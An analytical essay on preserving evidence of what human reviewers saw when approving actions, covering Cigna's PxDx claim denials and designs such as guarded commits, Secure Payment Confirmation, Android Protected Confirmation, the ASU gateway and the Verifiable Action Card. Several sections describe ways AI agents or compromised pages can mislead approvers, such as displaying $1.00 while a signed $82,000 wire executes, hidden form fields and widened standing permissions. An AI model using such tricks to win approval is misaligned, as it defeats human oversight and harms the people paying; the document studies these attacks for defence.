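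Suppose the page for the $82,000 wire also displays a fraud score of 12 out of 100, the balance of the paying account, and a language model's two-sentence summary of the supplier's emails. The manager approves because the score is low. The signed action contains only the type, amount, beneficiary and currency, so no renderer can reproduce the fraud score from it.

What appeared on the screen, m, depended on more than the action:

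m = D(T(a, s), e)

- a is the signed action, as before.
- s is everything else that the page read, such as database values, scores and text from a model.
- T is the template, the code that turns a and s into a page.
- e is the reviewer's environment, meaning the device, browser, window size and language settings. D is the browser's work of drawing the page there.

The receipt preserves a. To rebuild m, the auditor also needs s, T and e.

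### Why running the page again gives a different screen

Most databases keep only current values. By the time an auditor opens the page, the balance has changed and the case file has new documents. A database that keeps its full history helps, but the auditor still has to know which values the page had loaded when the manager pressed approve, because pages often display values that are a few minutes old.

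Text written by a language model is harder to recover. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a summary with a different emphasis, and the provider may have withdrawn the version that produced the original. A fraud score is also hard to recover if the bank has since retrained the model that produced it, because the page might show 71 today even though the manager saw 12.

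Developers also change templates. An update might move the score to a second tab or raise the threshold at which it turns red, and old approvals would then open in the new layout.

Two people can see different things even when the data and code are the same. Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Does It Render Everywhere?*, opened static web pages on nine combinations of device and browser. Of 203 pages that AI tools had built from pictures of existing designs, 68% had a visible fault in at least one combination, as did 24 of 60 pages written by people. Nearly all the faults in the AI-built pages appeared when the device changed, and only 1% of those pages failed solely because of a different browser. Typically a phone made the text too small or cut off part of the page. Some of the designs came from a deliberately difficult collection and none was an approval screen, so the rates may not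 apply to approval screens. But an auditor who opens an archived page on a desktop could easily read an amount that was cut off on the reviewer's phone. Recording the device and window size takes a few bytes per approval, and the auditor would then at least know which screen to imitate.

### What Cigna's doctors had in front of them

This kind of missing evidence is central to a dispute over the American health insurer Cigna. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. For some cheap tests and treatments, Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Software compares the treatment code on a claim with the diagnosis codes for which Cigna considers that treatment necessary. If they match, Cigna pays automatically. Otherwise, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on Cigna's staff, who can sign the denial.

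In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined. One director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the average rate. A former Cigna doctor said that 50 denials took ten seconds.

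Former employees and Cigna describe the doctors' work differently. The employees told ProPublica that directors saw no patient records and signed denials in batches. Two former doctors added that the claims lacked basic facts such as the patient's gender. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says directors could approve a denial after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

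Neither account says the screen showed the patient's full medical file. The dispute seems to be over whether directors examined the data they did have for each claim individually. The average time per claim can't settle this, because a director who studies a list of 50 claims for a minute and signs them all has the same average as one who opens each claim for 1.2 seconds. Neither has long to think about a patient, but a court might treat the two differently.

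Cigna (2025) admits in its answer to the complaint that it has used PxDx software to determine whether services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". In *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process*, Cigna describes it as simple sorting technology for about 50 low-cost procedures and reports that 94% of the claims in the process are paid automatically. That percentage does not show how carefully directors reviewed the other 6%.

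So far the court has had to work from by-products of the process. Six patients sued in July 2023. Cigna argued that PxDx had never touched the claims of three of them, and one of its medical officers, Julie Kessel, swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider. Cigna had no such letters for these three, and the plaintiffs offered no contrary evidence. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found no genuine dispute that PxDx had not been used on their claims, so the three could not pursue the parts of the case about PxDx.

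The ruling is understandable on that evidence, but a missing letter rules out PxDx only if Cigna's system always sent and filed a letter when PxDx was used. This is the same completeness assumption as with the March emails. The letters can also be contested. Another plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, alleges receiving a PxDx denial letter in June 2016, which Cigna denies sending.

The same order dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits. It let some plaintiffs continue with claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition because, according to Courthouse News, Cigna's own terms required a human doctor to evaluate the need for care. A third plaintiff withdrew from those claims under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two. When the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) was filed twelve days later, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages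 and lawyers were still questioning its witnesses. The parties proposed 29 October 2026 for the plaintiffs' request to represent a wider class of patients, with further briefs until March 2027. The central question about the doctors' reviews remains open, and the trial date is 30 November 2027.

### Three ways to keep the evidence

An operator can preserve the inputs to the page, the text that came out, or a picture of the result.

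| What the operator keeps | What an auditor can establish | What stays open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen inputs and the template version | What the page should have displayed | Whether it did, and what the reviewer consulted elsewhere | Copies of case data, and old software that still runs |
| The shown text, or its digest | Which text the software recorded at approval | Whether the text described the action, and whether it appeared | Little storage, but a digest is of little use once the text is lost |
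| A recording of the screen | What the recorder captured, including scrolling and timing | Whether the displayed facts were true, and whether the reviewer read them | Confidential data in every frame, and surveillance of staff |

For a high-stakes decision, both a snapshot and a screenshot should probably be kept. Only the snapshot shows where a number came from, but the screenshot can show that the number was off the edge of the window.

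### Freezing the evidence before the decision

Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Commits*, give the most developed version of the snapshot approach. Their main example is a coding agent that wants to merge its changes into a project. Before approving, a reviewer looks at the changes, the test results, the warnings from automatic code checks and the project's rules. In a guarded commit, the merge can't happen unless the system has stored that evidence together with the decision:

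1. A component called the transaction manager fixes the version of the approval policy and the state of the ledger, a log to which the system can only add.
2. The system assembles the evidence that the policy requires into a snapshot. The review page has to draw from the stored items and record its own version and the version of the evidence format.
3. The reviewer approves, edits or rejects.
4. The system adds the decision, the reviewer's identity and credentials, and the evidence to the ledger.
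5. An adapter, the only component with the password or key for the merge, checks the ledger entry and then merges or refuses.

The adapter applies four conditions. The program's route must have passed through the required approval. The decision must have been made under the policy version and ledger state that the manager fixed. The digest of the item about to be merged must match the one in the approval record, so any later change to the item invalidates the approval. If the system reused an earlier decision or applied an automatic rule, it must have written a new entry justifying this.

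Storing the snapshot first and drawing the page from it prevents a mismatch that could mislead an auditor. If the page queried the live database and a separate process took the snapshot a few seconds later, the data could change in between, and the record would be wrong even though nobody had tampered with it.

For the wire, the snapshot would contain the score of 12, the balance shown on the page, and the text of the model's two-sentence summary. Keeping the prompt instead of the text would be a mistake, because running it again produces a new summary. Bindschaedler and colleagues distinguish four ways to replay a decision, from playing back the stored record to running everything again on live systems. The two intermediate modes reuse some stored results and fetch or recompute others. If a model or a live database supplied part of the original screen, only playback can recover it.

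The reviewer's signature can cover the snapshot too. If the signed context included a digest of s and the version of T alongside h(a), the operator couldn't substitute a different fraud score afterwards. The auditor would still need a saved copy of the template's code, because the version number only identifies it.

There is little evidence that the design captures what a reviewer saw. Bindschaedler and colleagues rebuilt approval records from 271,035 past decisions in code review, translation and writing assistance. In all 252,386 cases where the data included the item under review, replaying the record gave the same digest as before. This shows that the storage scheme returns what someone put in. The researchers didn't test whether a reviewer's screen matched the stored evidence, and replay can't recover anything the reviewer saw or heard outside the snapshot, such as another browser tab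 or a phone call to the supplier.

The design also relies on the manager, the ledger and the adapter being trustworthy, so an operator who controls all three can still fake the record. It protects mainly against the agent, provided the agent has no other way to get the merge key.

Reused approvals need particular care in an audit. To save work, the system may apply an earlier decision to a new case that matches it exactly on a chosen list of features. In the translation data, the list was the source passage, the language pair and the policy version. Reuse would have skipped 16.8% of reviews, and roughly a third of the reused decisions would have differed from the human's. Those differences aren't necessarily errors, since two careful editors may disagree. But the list left out the machine's draft translation, which is the text the person was editing. An entry that counts as an approval may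 therefore rest on a screen someone saw months ago, for a different draft. The auditor has to trace the new entry back to the original decision, and Bindschaedler and colleagues require the system to store that link.

### Storing the shown text

A simpler method is to save the words themselves. Three proposals do this for approvals given to software agents. They differ in who signs and in whether the record contains readable text.

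| Proposal | What it stores | Who signs |
|---|---|---|
| OASNT | Digest of the text | A key in the reviewer's device |
| OAuth Authorization Evidence | The full text, the kind of click, the time and optionally the version of the page | The server that grants access |
| DRS consent record | Digest of the text, with the method, time, session and language | Whoever issues the permission |

With OASNT, Thallapelly's device-signed token, storing only a digest of the text is enough because a fixed rule generates the text from the action. The digest therefore doesn't cover anything on the screen that wasn't generated from the action. For it to cover the fraud score, the score would have to be one of the action's parameters, and the bank would need the same score to check the text. The token also includes the device's own report of its condition (clean, compromised or unknown), but Thallapelly warns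 that a fully compromised device may report itself clean.

OAuth is the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" pages. A server asks the user for consent and issues an access token, which the app presents to other services. *Authorization Evidence and Audit Trail for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting the displayed text inside that token. In its example, a shopping agent's user confirms "Add items under $50 to cart". A separate field records that the user had asked for "cheap" items and that the system turned this into a $50 limit. This record is useful in a dispute because it shows where the system interpreted a vague request. The paper is a draft, and this version was due to expire on 18 September 2026.

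The server sends a page and receives a click but cannot observe the screen in between, so Liu and colleagues go too far in stating that its signature proves the server witnessed the user's consent. In their design, the signature over the evidence covers the text, the click and the session, but no field that names the permitted operation. The access token links the evidence to that operation because it contains both and has its own signature. An archive should therefore keep the whole token, since saving only the evidence would lose that link.

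A service that receives the token may check that the text matches the requested operation, but the draft gives no procedure for this. A person can judge whether "Add items under $50 to cart" fits a purchase of $49, but a program needs a rule for comparing free-form text with the operation.

### A valid digest of the wrong text

DRS is a toolkit for giving agents limited permissions. Its documentation, *Human Consent Records*, explains that an agent's permissions are structured data that a user can't be expected to understand. The toolkit therefore translates them into plain sentences and stores a SHA-256 digest of those sentences as evidence of what the user saw.

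The documentation's own sample output misstates the permissions. They set a spending limit of 50 US dollars, but with the language set to British English, the output reads "Cannot spend more than £50.00", which is a higher limit. Another setting denies write access, but the text has no line for it, and the user reads that the agent may save files. A digest of these sentences would still verify despite both errors.

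The sample code also shows why a digest is not evidence that the text was displayed. It generates the text, stores it in a variable and computes the digest from that variable. Between these steps, where the program should show the text and wait for a click, the code has only a comment for the developer to replace. If the developer forgot to replace it, the program would still produce a record with the method "explicit-ui-click", the time and a correct digest, though no user had seen or clicked anything.

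Write t for the stored text and d for its digest. Checking d against t establishes that t is the text the software recorded. An auditor needs separate evidence for two other statements:

- t describes a. The pound sign makes this false.
- t = m, meaning that the text appeared on the screen. The missing dialog makes this false, as does a page that records one text and displays another.

Re-derivation can test the first statement, but when the screen held more than the signed data, it works only for some lines. The amount and beneficiary of the wire can be checked against a, but "fraud risk 12" can be checked only against a snapshot. It makes sense to store the two kinds of line separately, so that an error in the amount isn't hidden among differences in a summary that nobody could reproduce.

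An auditor who holds only d for a DRS record would have to translate the permissions again in the recorded language, with the same version of the toolkit, but the sample record doesn't include that version. If the result doesn't match, the auditor can't tell whether the text was false or the software was updated. Keeping the full text avoids this problem and takes perhaps a kilobyte per approval.

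### Recording the screen

A recording comes closest to m. It can show that a warning was below the bottom of the window, or that the reviewer never scrolled to it. For the Cigna denials, it would show whether directors opened individual claims or selected a list and pressed one button, which we can't tell from the figure of 1.2 seconds per case.

Air accident investigators have faced the same problem. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, investigators eventually had data from the flight recorders, but they had to reconstruct what was shown by the flight directors, the guidance bars on the pilots' displays that show how to pitch and bank the aircraft. They recommended image recorders for the instrument panel. Similarly, a log of an approval system's state is a poor substitute for a picture of the screen if the dispute is about what the reviewer was looking at.

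The value of a recording depends on where the recorder is. If the approval page takes its own screenshot, an attacker who controls the page can supply a false one, just as they could supply false text to be stored. A recording made by the operating system is harder to falsify, and one made by a camera outside the computer is harder still. Some "session replay" products log changes to the page and redraw it later instead of storing images, so the auditor sees a reconstruction that depends on having the right fonts, images and styles.

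A recording also needs a link to the signed action. A video of a manager approving a payment at 10:14 is ambiguous if three payments were waiting. Storing the action's digest with the recording and the recording's digest with the approval would connect them.

Still images are cheap to store. At an assumed 300 kilobytes per approval, 10,000 approvals a month take up about 3 gigabytes. The bigger problem is that images capture everything on the screen, including the next customer's file in another window or a private message that appears during the capture.

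### Privacy and retention

All three methods create a second copy of data that the operator may already struggle to protect. Liu and colleagues tell implementers to set retention periods, provide a way to delete evidence, and restrict who can read it. Their method puts the text inside the access token, so every service that receives the token can read the text unless the server encrypts it.

They also require the server to record exactly what it displayed, and they recommend limiting the displayed text to what is necessary and avoiding personal data. The server can do both only by showing the user less, which may be fine for a shopping cart. For a payment, though, shorter displays made it easier for harmful requests to get past the simulated reviewer described earlier, so privacy is a bad reason to leave the beneficiary off the screen.

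A digest kept in place of the text can still reveal the text. If someone knows the template and lacks only the fraud score, a whole number from 0 to 100, they can hash all 101 possible texts on a laptop almost instantly and find the one that matches. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the operator keeps that value as secret as the text. It also allows for deletion when the digest is in a ledger that nobody may alter, because the operator can keep the text and the random value in a separate store and delete both, after which the digest reveals practically nothing.

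The retention period is harder to choose. Cigna says it denied Rentsch's claim on 27 February 2018. The lawsuit began in July 2023, and the trial, if it starts on time, will come almost ten years after the denial. Cigna argued that the health plan allowed only three years to sue, but Rentsch's fiduciary-duty claim survived. An insurer that deleted its screen evidence after three years would have had only its employees' memories to rely on when the lawsuit began.

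Storage cost alone needn't force early deletion of records for decisions like these. The items Cigna lists (procedure, diagnosis code, policy and basic claim data) might take two kilobytes per claim if each record pointed to one stored copy of the policy version, or about 600 megabytes for 300,000 denials. Such a snapshot would establish what the system could display. To show whether a director opened a claim, the insurer would also need a timestamped log of page views. Staff may reasonably regard that log as surveillance, though Cigna already sends its directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they have cleared.

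### From a record to a legal finding

A large archive may still lack the evidence needed to answer a court's question. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) proposes an evidentiary-adequacy criterion to test whether an archive has that evidence. The criterion applies to yes-or-no findings about particular events, not to broader judgments such as whether a system is fair.

Let D be the finding and E the record. E answers D if some procedure f exists such that f(E) gives the correct answer in every case within D's scope. This is the two-worlds argument in another form, since if the same record could exist whether D is true or false, no such procedure exists. Janssen's criterion is that E must contain two things:

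- typing, which assigns the recorded events to the categories that the law uses
- the relation between events on which the answer depends, such as who had authority, what came from what, or which happened first

Janssen applies this to four questions, mostly with the EU's AI Act in mind, and compares them with a plain log of which actions ran, when they ran, and whether the system permitted them.

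| Question | What the plain log lacks |
|---|---|
| Did protected data leave the controlled environment? | The class of the data and the kind of boundary it crossed |
| Was a human able to intervene? | Who had the authority to stop the action, and how long they had to do it |
| Did an information barrier hold? | Whether the message sent to one side came from material read on the other |
| Was delegated authority valid when used? | The grant, its scope, any revocation, and the timing |

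The same test works for a screen. Suppose a court wants to know whether Cigna displayed the diagnosis code to the director before the director signed a given denial. The court can't tell from a log with "page loaded, 10:14" and "batch signed, 10:15". The typing has to distinguish data that appeared on the screen from data that the page loaded in the background. The relation has to connect this claim, this director and this signature in the right order. If one signature covers 50 claims, the record needs that connection for each claim.

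Both elements are necessary but not sufficient. A record can have the right structure and still be false or incomplete, and Janssen states that the criterion makes a record readable but doesn't ensure that it is truthful. The criterion also doesn't cover information that a person carries from one screen to another.

The proof seems close to circular, because it defines a plain log as one without certain facts and then shows that the log can't answer questions about those facts. The criterion is still a useful checklist for deciding what to store. Whether it is more than that depends on how often real logs already contain enough for experts to fill the gaps. Janssen plans to test this by giving the same cases to three panels of experts: one with a plain log, one with a log plus a record of what came from what, and one with both the typing and the relations. If the first panel does as well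 as the last on questions about relations, the criterion is false or trivial for such cases. Janssen had no results to report in July 2026.

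## Which devices and browsers can vouch for what they displayed?

An auditor can re-derive what the screen should have shown, but finding out what it did show requires evidence from a trusted display path, which is hardware or software that shows text to the reviewer and that the proposing system can't alter. The path is most useful if it also controls the signing key, because it can then block the signing of anything it hasn't displayed. A hardware wallet with clear signing does this for cryptocurrency transactions.

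Phone and browser makers have built something similar for ordinary payments, and two designs from 2026 are meant for approving AI agents' actions. The table compares them with an ordinary passkey, which displays nothing.

| Mechanism | Who draws the text | What the key signs | What a relying party has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey alone | The web page | The challenge and the page's origin | The page |
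| Secure Payment Confirmation | The browser | The amount, the payee and the challenge | The browser and the operating system |
| Android Protected Confirmation | An isolated part of the phone | The displayed text and some undisplayed data | The phone's firmware and display hardware |
| ASU gateway | The gateway's page, on the reviewer's phone | A digest of the whole action | The gateway, its page and the phone |
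| Verifiable Action Card | The interface of the agent's browser | Nothing | The browser and the computer it runs on |

### Dynamic linking in European payments

In the European Union, the law requires banks to connect the display with the authentication. Article 5 of Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389, which sets the technical rules for authenticating customers under the EU's second payment services directive (PSD2), requires dynamic linking. According to Kodathala and colleagues, this means that the authentication code for a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while authenticating, and changing either must invalidate the code.

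For the $82,000 wire, the bank would have to show "$82,000" and "account X" and issue a code that works only for that payment. The code would not work if malware changed the account afterwards, but if the change came first, the customer would have to notice the wrong account on the display, which many people in the banking experiments failed to do.

Article 5 also requires payment providers to protect the integrity of the information displayed to the payer. But it lets them choose the technology, and it doesn't require a signed record of the display that an outsider could check years later. The Payment Services Regulation, which the European Commission proposed in 2023 to replace PSD2's rules for payment providers, keeps dynamic linking.

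The dynamic linking rule covers only a transaction's amount and payee. That is enough for many payments, but an email or a file deletion has neither. Kodathala and colleagues therefore extend the rule to every detail of an agent's action.

### Passkeys and the extension that W3C dropped

With an ordinary passkey, a relying party can check the key, the challenge and the website, but it has to trust the page about what text the reviewer saw.

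The first version of the Web Authentication standard, published in 2019, included an optional transaction-text extension, txAuthSimple, that let a website send a short text along with the challenge. The authenticator (the phone or security key that holds the passkey) would display the text before asking for a fingerprint or PIN. Its signed response would contain the text as displayed, including any line breaks the device had added. A bank could have compared that text with the payment it was about to make.

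The extension had little browser support, and W3C left it out of the next version in 2021. Many security keys have no screen, so they could not have supported it.

Without the extension, a developer who wants a passkey signature over a payment has to put the payment details, or a digest of them, in the challenge. Schrock's receipts and the ASU gateway do this. W3C's *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026) objects to the practice for three reasons. The challenge exists to stop attackers from replaying old responses. There is no standard format for payment details inside it, so each bank would have to invent one. And browsers have no defined way to show the user what it contains.

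The first two objections don't seem serious for agent approvals, because a challenge that includes a fresh random value still prevents replay and published specifications can standardize a format. The third is the central problem in this subject, and W3C addresses it by having the browser draw the text.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

Secure Payment Confirmation is a feature that web pages can call on during a checkout. It works as follows:

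1. The bank gives the merchant a random challenge and the identifiers of the customer's passkeys.
2. The merchant's page passes these to the browser with the amount, the currency, the card to be charged, and the payee's name or web address.
3. The browser presents the details in its own interface, which code on the page can't alter.
4. If the customer accepts, the browser adds the same details to the data that the passkey signs.
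5. The bank checks the signature and compares the signed details with the payment that the merchant has requested.

Suppose a dishonest page is designed to show the manager $1.00 and have the bank pay $82,000. The manager and the bank both see whatever amount the page gives the browser. If that amount is $1.00, the bank refuses to pay $82,000 on that signature, and if it is $82,000, the manager sees it. W3C lists malicious code on a trusted website among the threats, and the Bybit attackers used this method.

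Under the specification, the signed data also reflects which images the browser displayed, which is what an auditor needs. If the browser can't load the picture of the bank card, it replaces the picture's address with an empty value before signing, so the bank can tell that the customer didn't see it. The browser may also leave out some of the merchant's logos, in which case it removes them from the signed data.

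W3C doesn't prescribe the wording or layout of the dialog, and the browser may adapt the dialog to the customer's language. An auditor can therefore learn which amount and payee the browser was supposed to show, but can't reconstruct the exact text or tell how prominent the amount was.

The payee's name is also whatever text the page supplies. A page could call the payee "Office Supplies Ltd" while the money goes to account X. The browser cannot connect the name with an account, so the bank has to check that they match. There are also no fields for an invoice number or the purpose of the payment.

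The passkey device signs a hash of whatever data the browser sends it without checking what the browser displayed, so malware that replaced the browser could show $1.00 and submit data for $82,000. Even a genuine browser has a mode for automated testing in which it skips the dialog and acts as if the user had seen and accepted the details. Under the specification, browsers are supposed to confirm that they are in a test before using this mode. But anyone with enough control of the browser to enable the mode can get a signed statement about a dialog that never appeared. W3C notes that banks already trust browsers enough to accept web payments, which is a fair point for a checkout but less reassuring for a large wire transfer from a computer that also runs an agent.

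A second phone wouldn't help here, because the specification calls for a passkey stored on the same device as the browser. People can copy some passkeys between their devices, and a payment regulator may want proof that the customer had a particular phone, so the specification also provides for an extra "browser-bound" key that never leaves the device. This key signs the same transaction details, but the browser controls it too, so it isn't independent evidence of what was displayed.

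The specification became a Candidate Recommendation in June 2023, which means that its features were stable and had been widely reviewed (W3C, 2023). The draft of 2 July 2026 is still at that stage, and needs two independent implementations that work together before it can advance. StandICT.eu, a European project on technical standards, describes the feature as shipping in Chrome and as a way for payment companies to meet the dynamic linking rule. A bank that relies on it still needs another method for customers whose browsers don't support it.

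### Android Protected Confirmation

Android Protected Confirmation doesn't require trust in the browser, or even in most of the operating system. Google launched it as an optional feature of Android 9, and the Pixel 3 and 3 XL were the first phones to support it (Google, 2018). Google hoped it would be useful for payments and for medical devices such as insulin pumps.

According to Google's *Protected Confirmation*, a program called Trusted UI draws the text inside the trusted execution environment, a part of the phone that runs separately from Android. The design is supposed to work even if an attacker has taken over Android and its kernel, the core of the operating system. When the user confirms, Trusted UI gives the phone's key store a cryptographic token for that exact message. The app must have created its signing key with a restriction that it can sign only messages confirmed this way.

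The relying party receives the signed message and a chain of certificates for the key. According to Google's *Android Protected Confirmation*, it should:

- verify the signature and the certificates
- confirm from the certificate that the key has the restriction
- check that the request is new, using a random value it issued earlier
- read the displayed text to find out what the user confirmed

The last step matters because the signature covers two things: the prompt text, which the user sees, and extra data, which the user doesn't. The extra data normally holds the random value and may also contain the transaction itself. Suppose that a compromised payment app submits:

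```
prompt text:  approve invoice, $1.00
extra data:   wire.release, 82000.00 USD, account X
```

Trusted UI correctly shows the first line, the manager confirms it, and the phone signs both that line and the extra data. A bank that takes its instructions from the extra data then pays out $82,000 on a valid signature. The signed data again differs from the displayed text, although every component of the phone worked as designed. Google warns relying parties never to assume that the extra data corresponds to the text.

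Google's developer reference, *ConfirmationPrompt*, recommends avoiding the problem by having the relying party run the same text generator as the phone and compare the two strings. This is re-derivation with a deterministic renderer, and it predates Schrock's drafts by eight years. A match here is good evidence that the manager's phone displayed "$82,000" and "account X", because r comes from the component that drew the text. In Schrock's audit, r came from a page that might misreport what it displayed, so a match didn't show what was on the screen.

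The evidence still depends on the phone's manufacturer. Google's *Protected Confirmation implementation* forbids notifications from covering the dialog and requires the phone to ignore input for at least one second so nobody accidentally confirms an unexpected dialog. If a call interrupts the dialog, the app has to treat the request as cancelled. Google also requires trusted firmware in every component involved and singles out the display panel's driver, which could prevent the user from seeing the text. A relying party can't inspect any of this, so it has to trust the manufacturer to have built the phone properly and the certificate issuer to have certified only phones that qualify.

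The phone also rejects prompts that are too long, so the feature suits "Pay $82,000 to account X?" better than a contract. It may be unavailable while accessibility services are running, which could exclude people who depend on a screen reader.

Few phones have ever supported Android Protected Confirmation. ROSS (2024), in *Google actually quietly killed Android's built-in secure transaction protection mechanism*, relays a report by the Android specialist Mishaal Rahman that Google deprecated the feature in December 2023, when Pixel was the only brand that supported it. Google gave its reasons in a change to Android's code, *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation* (copy hosted by OmniROM, an independent version of Android). Each manufacturer had to write and maintain display code for its own hardware, with no shared version to start from, and app developers hadn't adopted the feature.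 Google pointed developers to keys that unlock after the user authenticates, but acknowledged that these are less secure. Such a key can show that someone unlocked it, but not what the screen displayed.

Google later withdrew the change. OmniROM's *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"* gives the reason as an inadvertent partial deprecation, which could mean that Google hadn't intended to deprecate the feature or that it had marked only part of it by mistake. The developer reference, last updated in February 2026, has no deprecation notice. The feature still officially exists, but the reversal didn't address the cost to manufacturers or the lack of interest from developers. An app has to check whether each phone supports the feature, and a bank would be unwise to assume that it does.

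Schrock names Protected Confirmation as one possible defence against software that attests one text and displays another, but doesn't define how to combine it with the receipts. Combining them would probably be simple. The app could use R(a) as the prompt text, if it is short enough, and put the action's digest in the extra data.

### The ASU gateway

The ASU gateway of Kodathala and colleagues, whose formal proofs came up earlier, uses an ordinary passkey and moves the job of drawing the text away from the agent. For the wire, the protocol runs like this:

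1. The agent sends the proposed wire to the gateway, optionally with an explanation. The agent holds only a session token, which doesn't let it approve anything.
2. The gateway converts the wire to canonical form, computes its digest h and consults its policy, which can allow the action, deny it or require approval. A first payment to account X requires approval.
3. The gateway stores the wire and gives the agent an identifier for the pending approval. The agent doesn't receive the card or the challenge.
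4. The manager opens the gateway's page on a phone and reads a card that the gateway has computed from the stored wire.
5. The manager approves, and the phone signs a challenge c that commits to h.
6. The gateway verifies the signature, the page's origin, and that the phone checked the manager's fingerprint, face or PIN. It keeps the signed response as a receipt.
7. The agent returns with the identifier. The gateway marks the approval as used and executes the stored wire, not whatever details the agent sends this time.

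The challenge is:

c = SHA-256(JCS({tag, h, id, n, g}))

Here tag is a fixed label for this version of the protocol, id identifies the approval, and n is a random value used once. The last field, g, holds the digest of a standing permission if the manager ticks "allow similar" and is otherwise empty. The values go in a structured object with named fields because, if the gateway joined them end to end, an identifier "12" followed by "3" would give the same bytes as "1" followed by "23", and one signature might fit two approvals.

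The standing permission can leave the amount free up to a limit and the wording of free text up to a maximum length, but never the recipient, account, file path or web address. The gateway also adds up small actions. By default, after five actions or $200 within ten minutes, the manager has to approve again, even if a standing permission covers the action.

Before hashing, the gateway removes differences that could hide an action's real target. It writes file paths out in full and follows symbolic links (files that point to other files) when the action will run on the gateway's own computer. Otherwise, a card could name a harmless file while the action changed a different one. These steps take little time. In tests on a laptop, the gateway responded to a request that needed approval in 3.5 milliseconds, excluding network delay and the manager's reading time.

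Anyone with the manager's public key can later verify the receipt offline. An auditor who also has the stored action can recompute h and the card. But the receipt contains no statement from the phone about what it displayed, so the auditor has to rely on the honest-page assumption from the formal proofs. Kodathala and colleagues also assume that nobody has compromised the gateway or the phone. If the operator runs the gateway, an outsider has to trust the operator about what the phone displayed, even though the operator can't forge the manager's signature.

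### Does the second device help?

Kodathala and colleagues compared the full design with a simpler one that shows the same card on the agent's own computer, without a phone or signature. They ran both against 28 scripted attack scenarios with five kinds of simulated approver, and the two designs gave the same result in 137 of the 140 comparisons. The results also matched in every comparison on the AgentDojo attacks.

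The remaining three comparisons all involved an attack that tries to extend a standing permission to a new recipient. The results differed because the full design offered an "allow similar" option and the cheaper one didn't, not because of the phone. With this option, the attack's success rate fell from 20% to 0% for a simulated approver who reads the main fields but sometimes overlooks a changed recipient. For a careless approver, the rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless tick also approved later actions.

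The second device, a phone, changed no measured attack outcome, which Kodathala and colleagues report as a negative result. They still value the phone for two reasons. Malicious code that takes over the agent's computer can also reach the card and the button displayed there, but it can't reach the phone. The phone also produces a signature that a third party can check.

The experiment is weak evidence against the phone because no attack in it tampered with the computer's display, so it couldn't have shown the first advantage. It is useful evidence that a truthful card on the same computer protects the reviewer just as well when an agent can lie but can't redraw the screen. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that the phone is worth using if the agent's computer may be compromised or if someone will later need proof of the approval. The second condition applies to every reviewer who might face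 an audit, since the design without the phone leaves no signed record.

### The Verifiable Action Card

In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) keep the approval on the same computer but move it out of the web page. They built a browser in which an AI agent clicks and types for the user. Both the agent and the page can mislead the user. In one example, a user asks the agent to save a bank transfer as a draft. The page has a button labelled "Save draft", but hidden form fields make it send 5,000 to an attacker. An approval prompt based on the label would ask the user to confirm "Save draft".

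Before the agent presses a button that commits the user to something, the browser reads the form itself. It shows the kind of action, the destination website, the recipient, the amount and any file on a card in its own interface, outside the page, so the page can't restyle the card or push part of it out of view. The card's most prominent button is "Deny". The browser also compares these details with what the user typed. It marks the action as elevated risk if the user never mentioned an outside recipient or the amount, or if the instruction didn't call for any commitment.

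A page could swap the recipient after the user approves. The browser therefore checks the outgoing request against the approved details and blocks it if the recipient or amount has changed.

Irshad and colleagues compared four arrangements in a test of 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks. They counted an attack as successful only if their server received the harmful submission.

| Approval step | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
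|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 80% |
| Prompt based on the button's label | 72% | 77% |
| Verifiable Action Card | 0% | 78% |
| Card, without marking page text as untrusted for the agent | 0% | 77% |

The card stopped the attacks with all five models in the main test, where attacks succeeded 68% to 100% of the time without any approval step, depending on the model. It also stopped them in a small separate run with GPT-4.1. The browser never wrongly blocked a legitimate task. The agents failed about a fifth of the legitimate tasks, mostly ones they also failed without an approval step.

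The 0% is weak evidence because a simple rule stood in for the user. With the label-based prompt, the rule was to refuse only if the prompt contained "delete", "transfer", "wire", "withdraw" or "pay" and the user's instruction didn't. With the card, the rule was to refuse whenever the browser had marked the action as elevated risk and approve everything else. This second rule didn't use the recipient or the amount, so the results would have been the same if the card had shown random letters beside the risk mark.

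The experiment therefore shows that the browser's risk rules, together with the final check, separated these 13 attacks from these 11 legitimate tasks. It doesn't show that people would notice the attacker's address on the card, and Irshad and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how often people catch attacks would require a study with human participants. The simulated human followed different rules for the label-based prompt and the card, and only one of those rules used a risk mark. This weakens Irshad and colleagues' argument that the simulated human was identical in both cases, so the difference must come from the truthful display. Kodathala and colleagues provide better evidence that a truthful card helps, because the language models they tested did read it.

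The number of trials is also small. Only two models, gpt-oss-120B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran the full set. Four arrangements of 24 scenarios, each repeated three times, would make 288 trials per model, but the results include only 115 and 133. Irshad and colleagues excluded trials in which the agent did nothing or reached no clear outcome, for example because the provider limited its requests, which presumably explains the gap. The other three models contributed a total of 45 trials, all from an earlier pilot.

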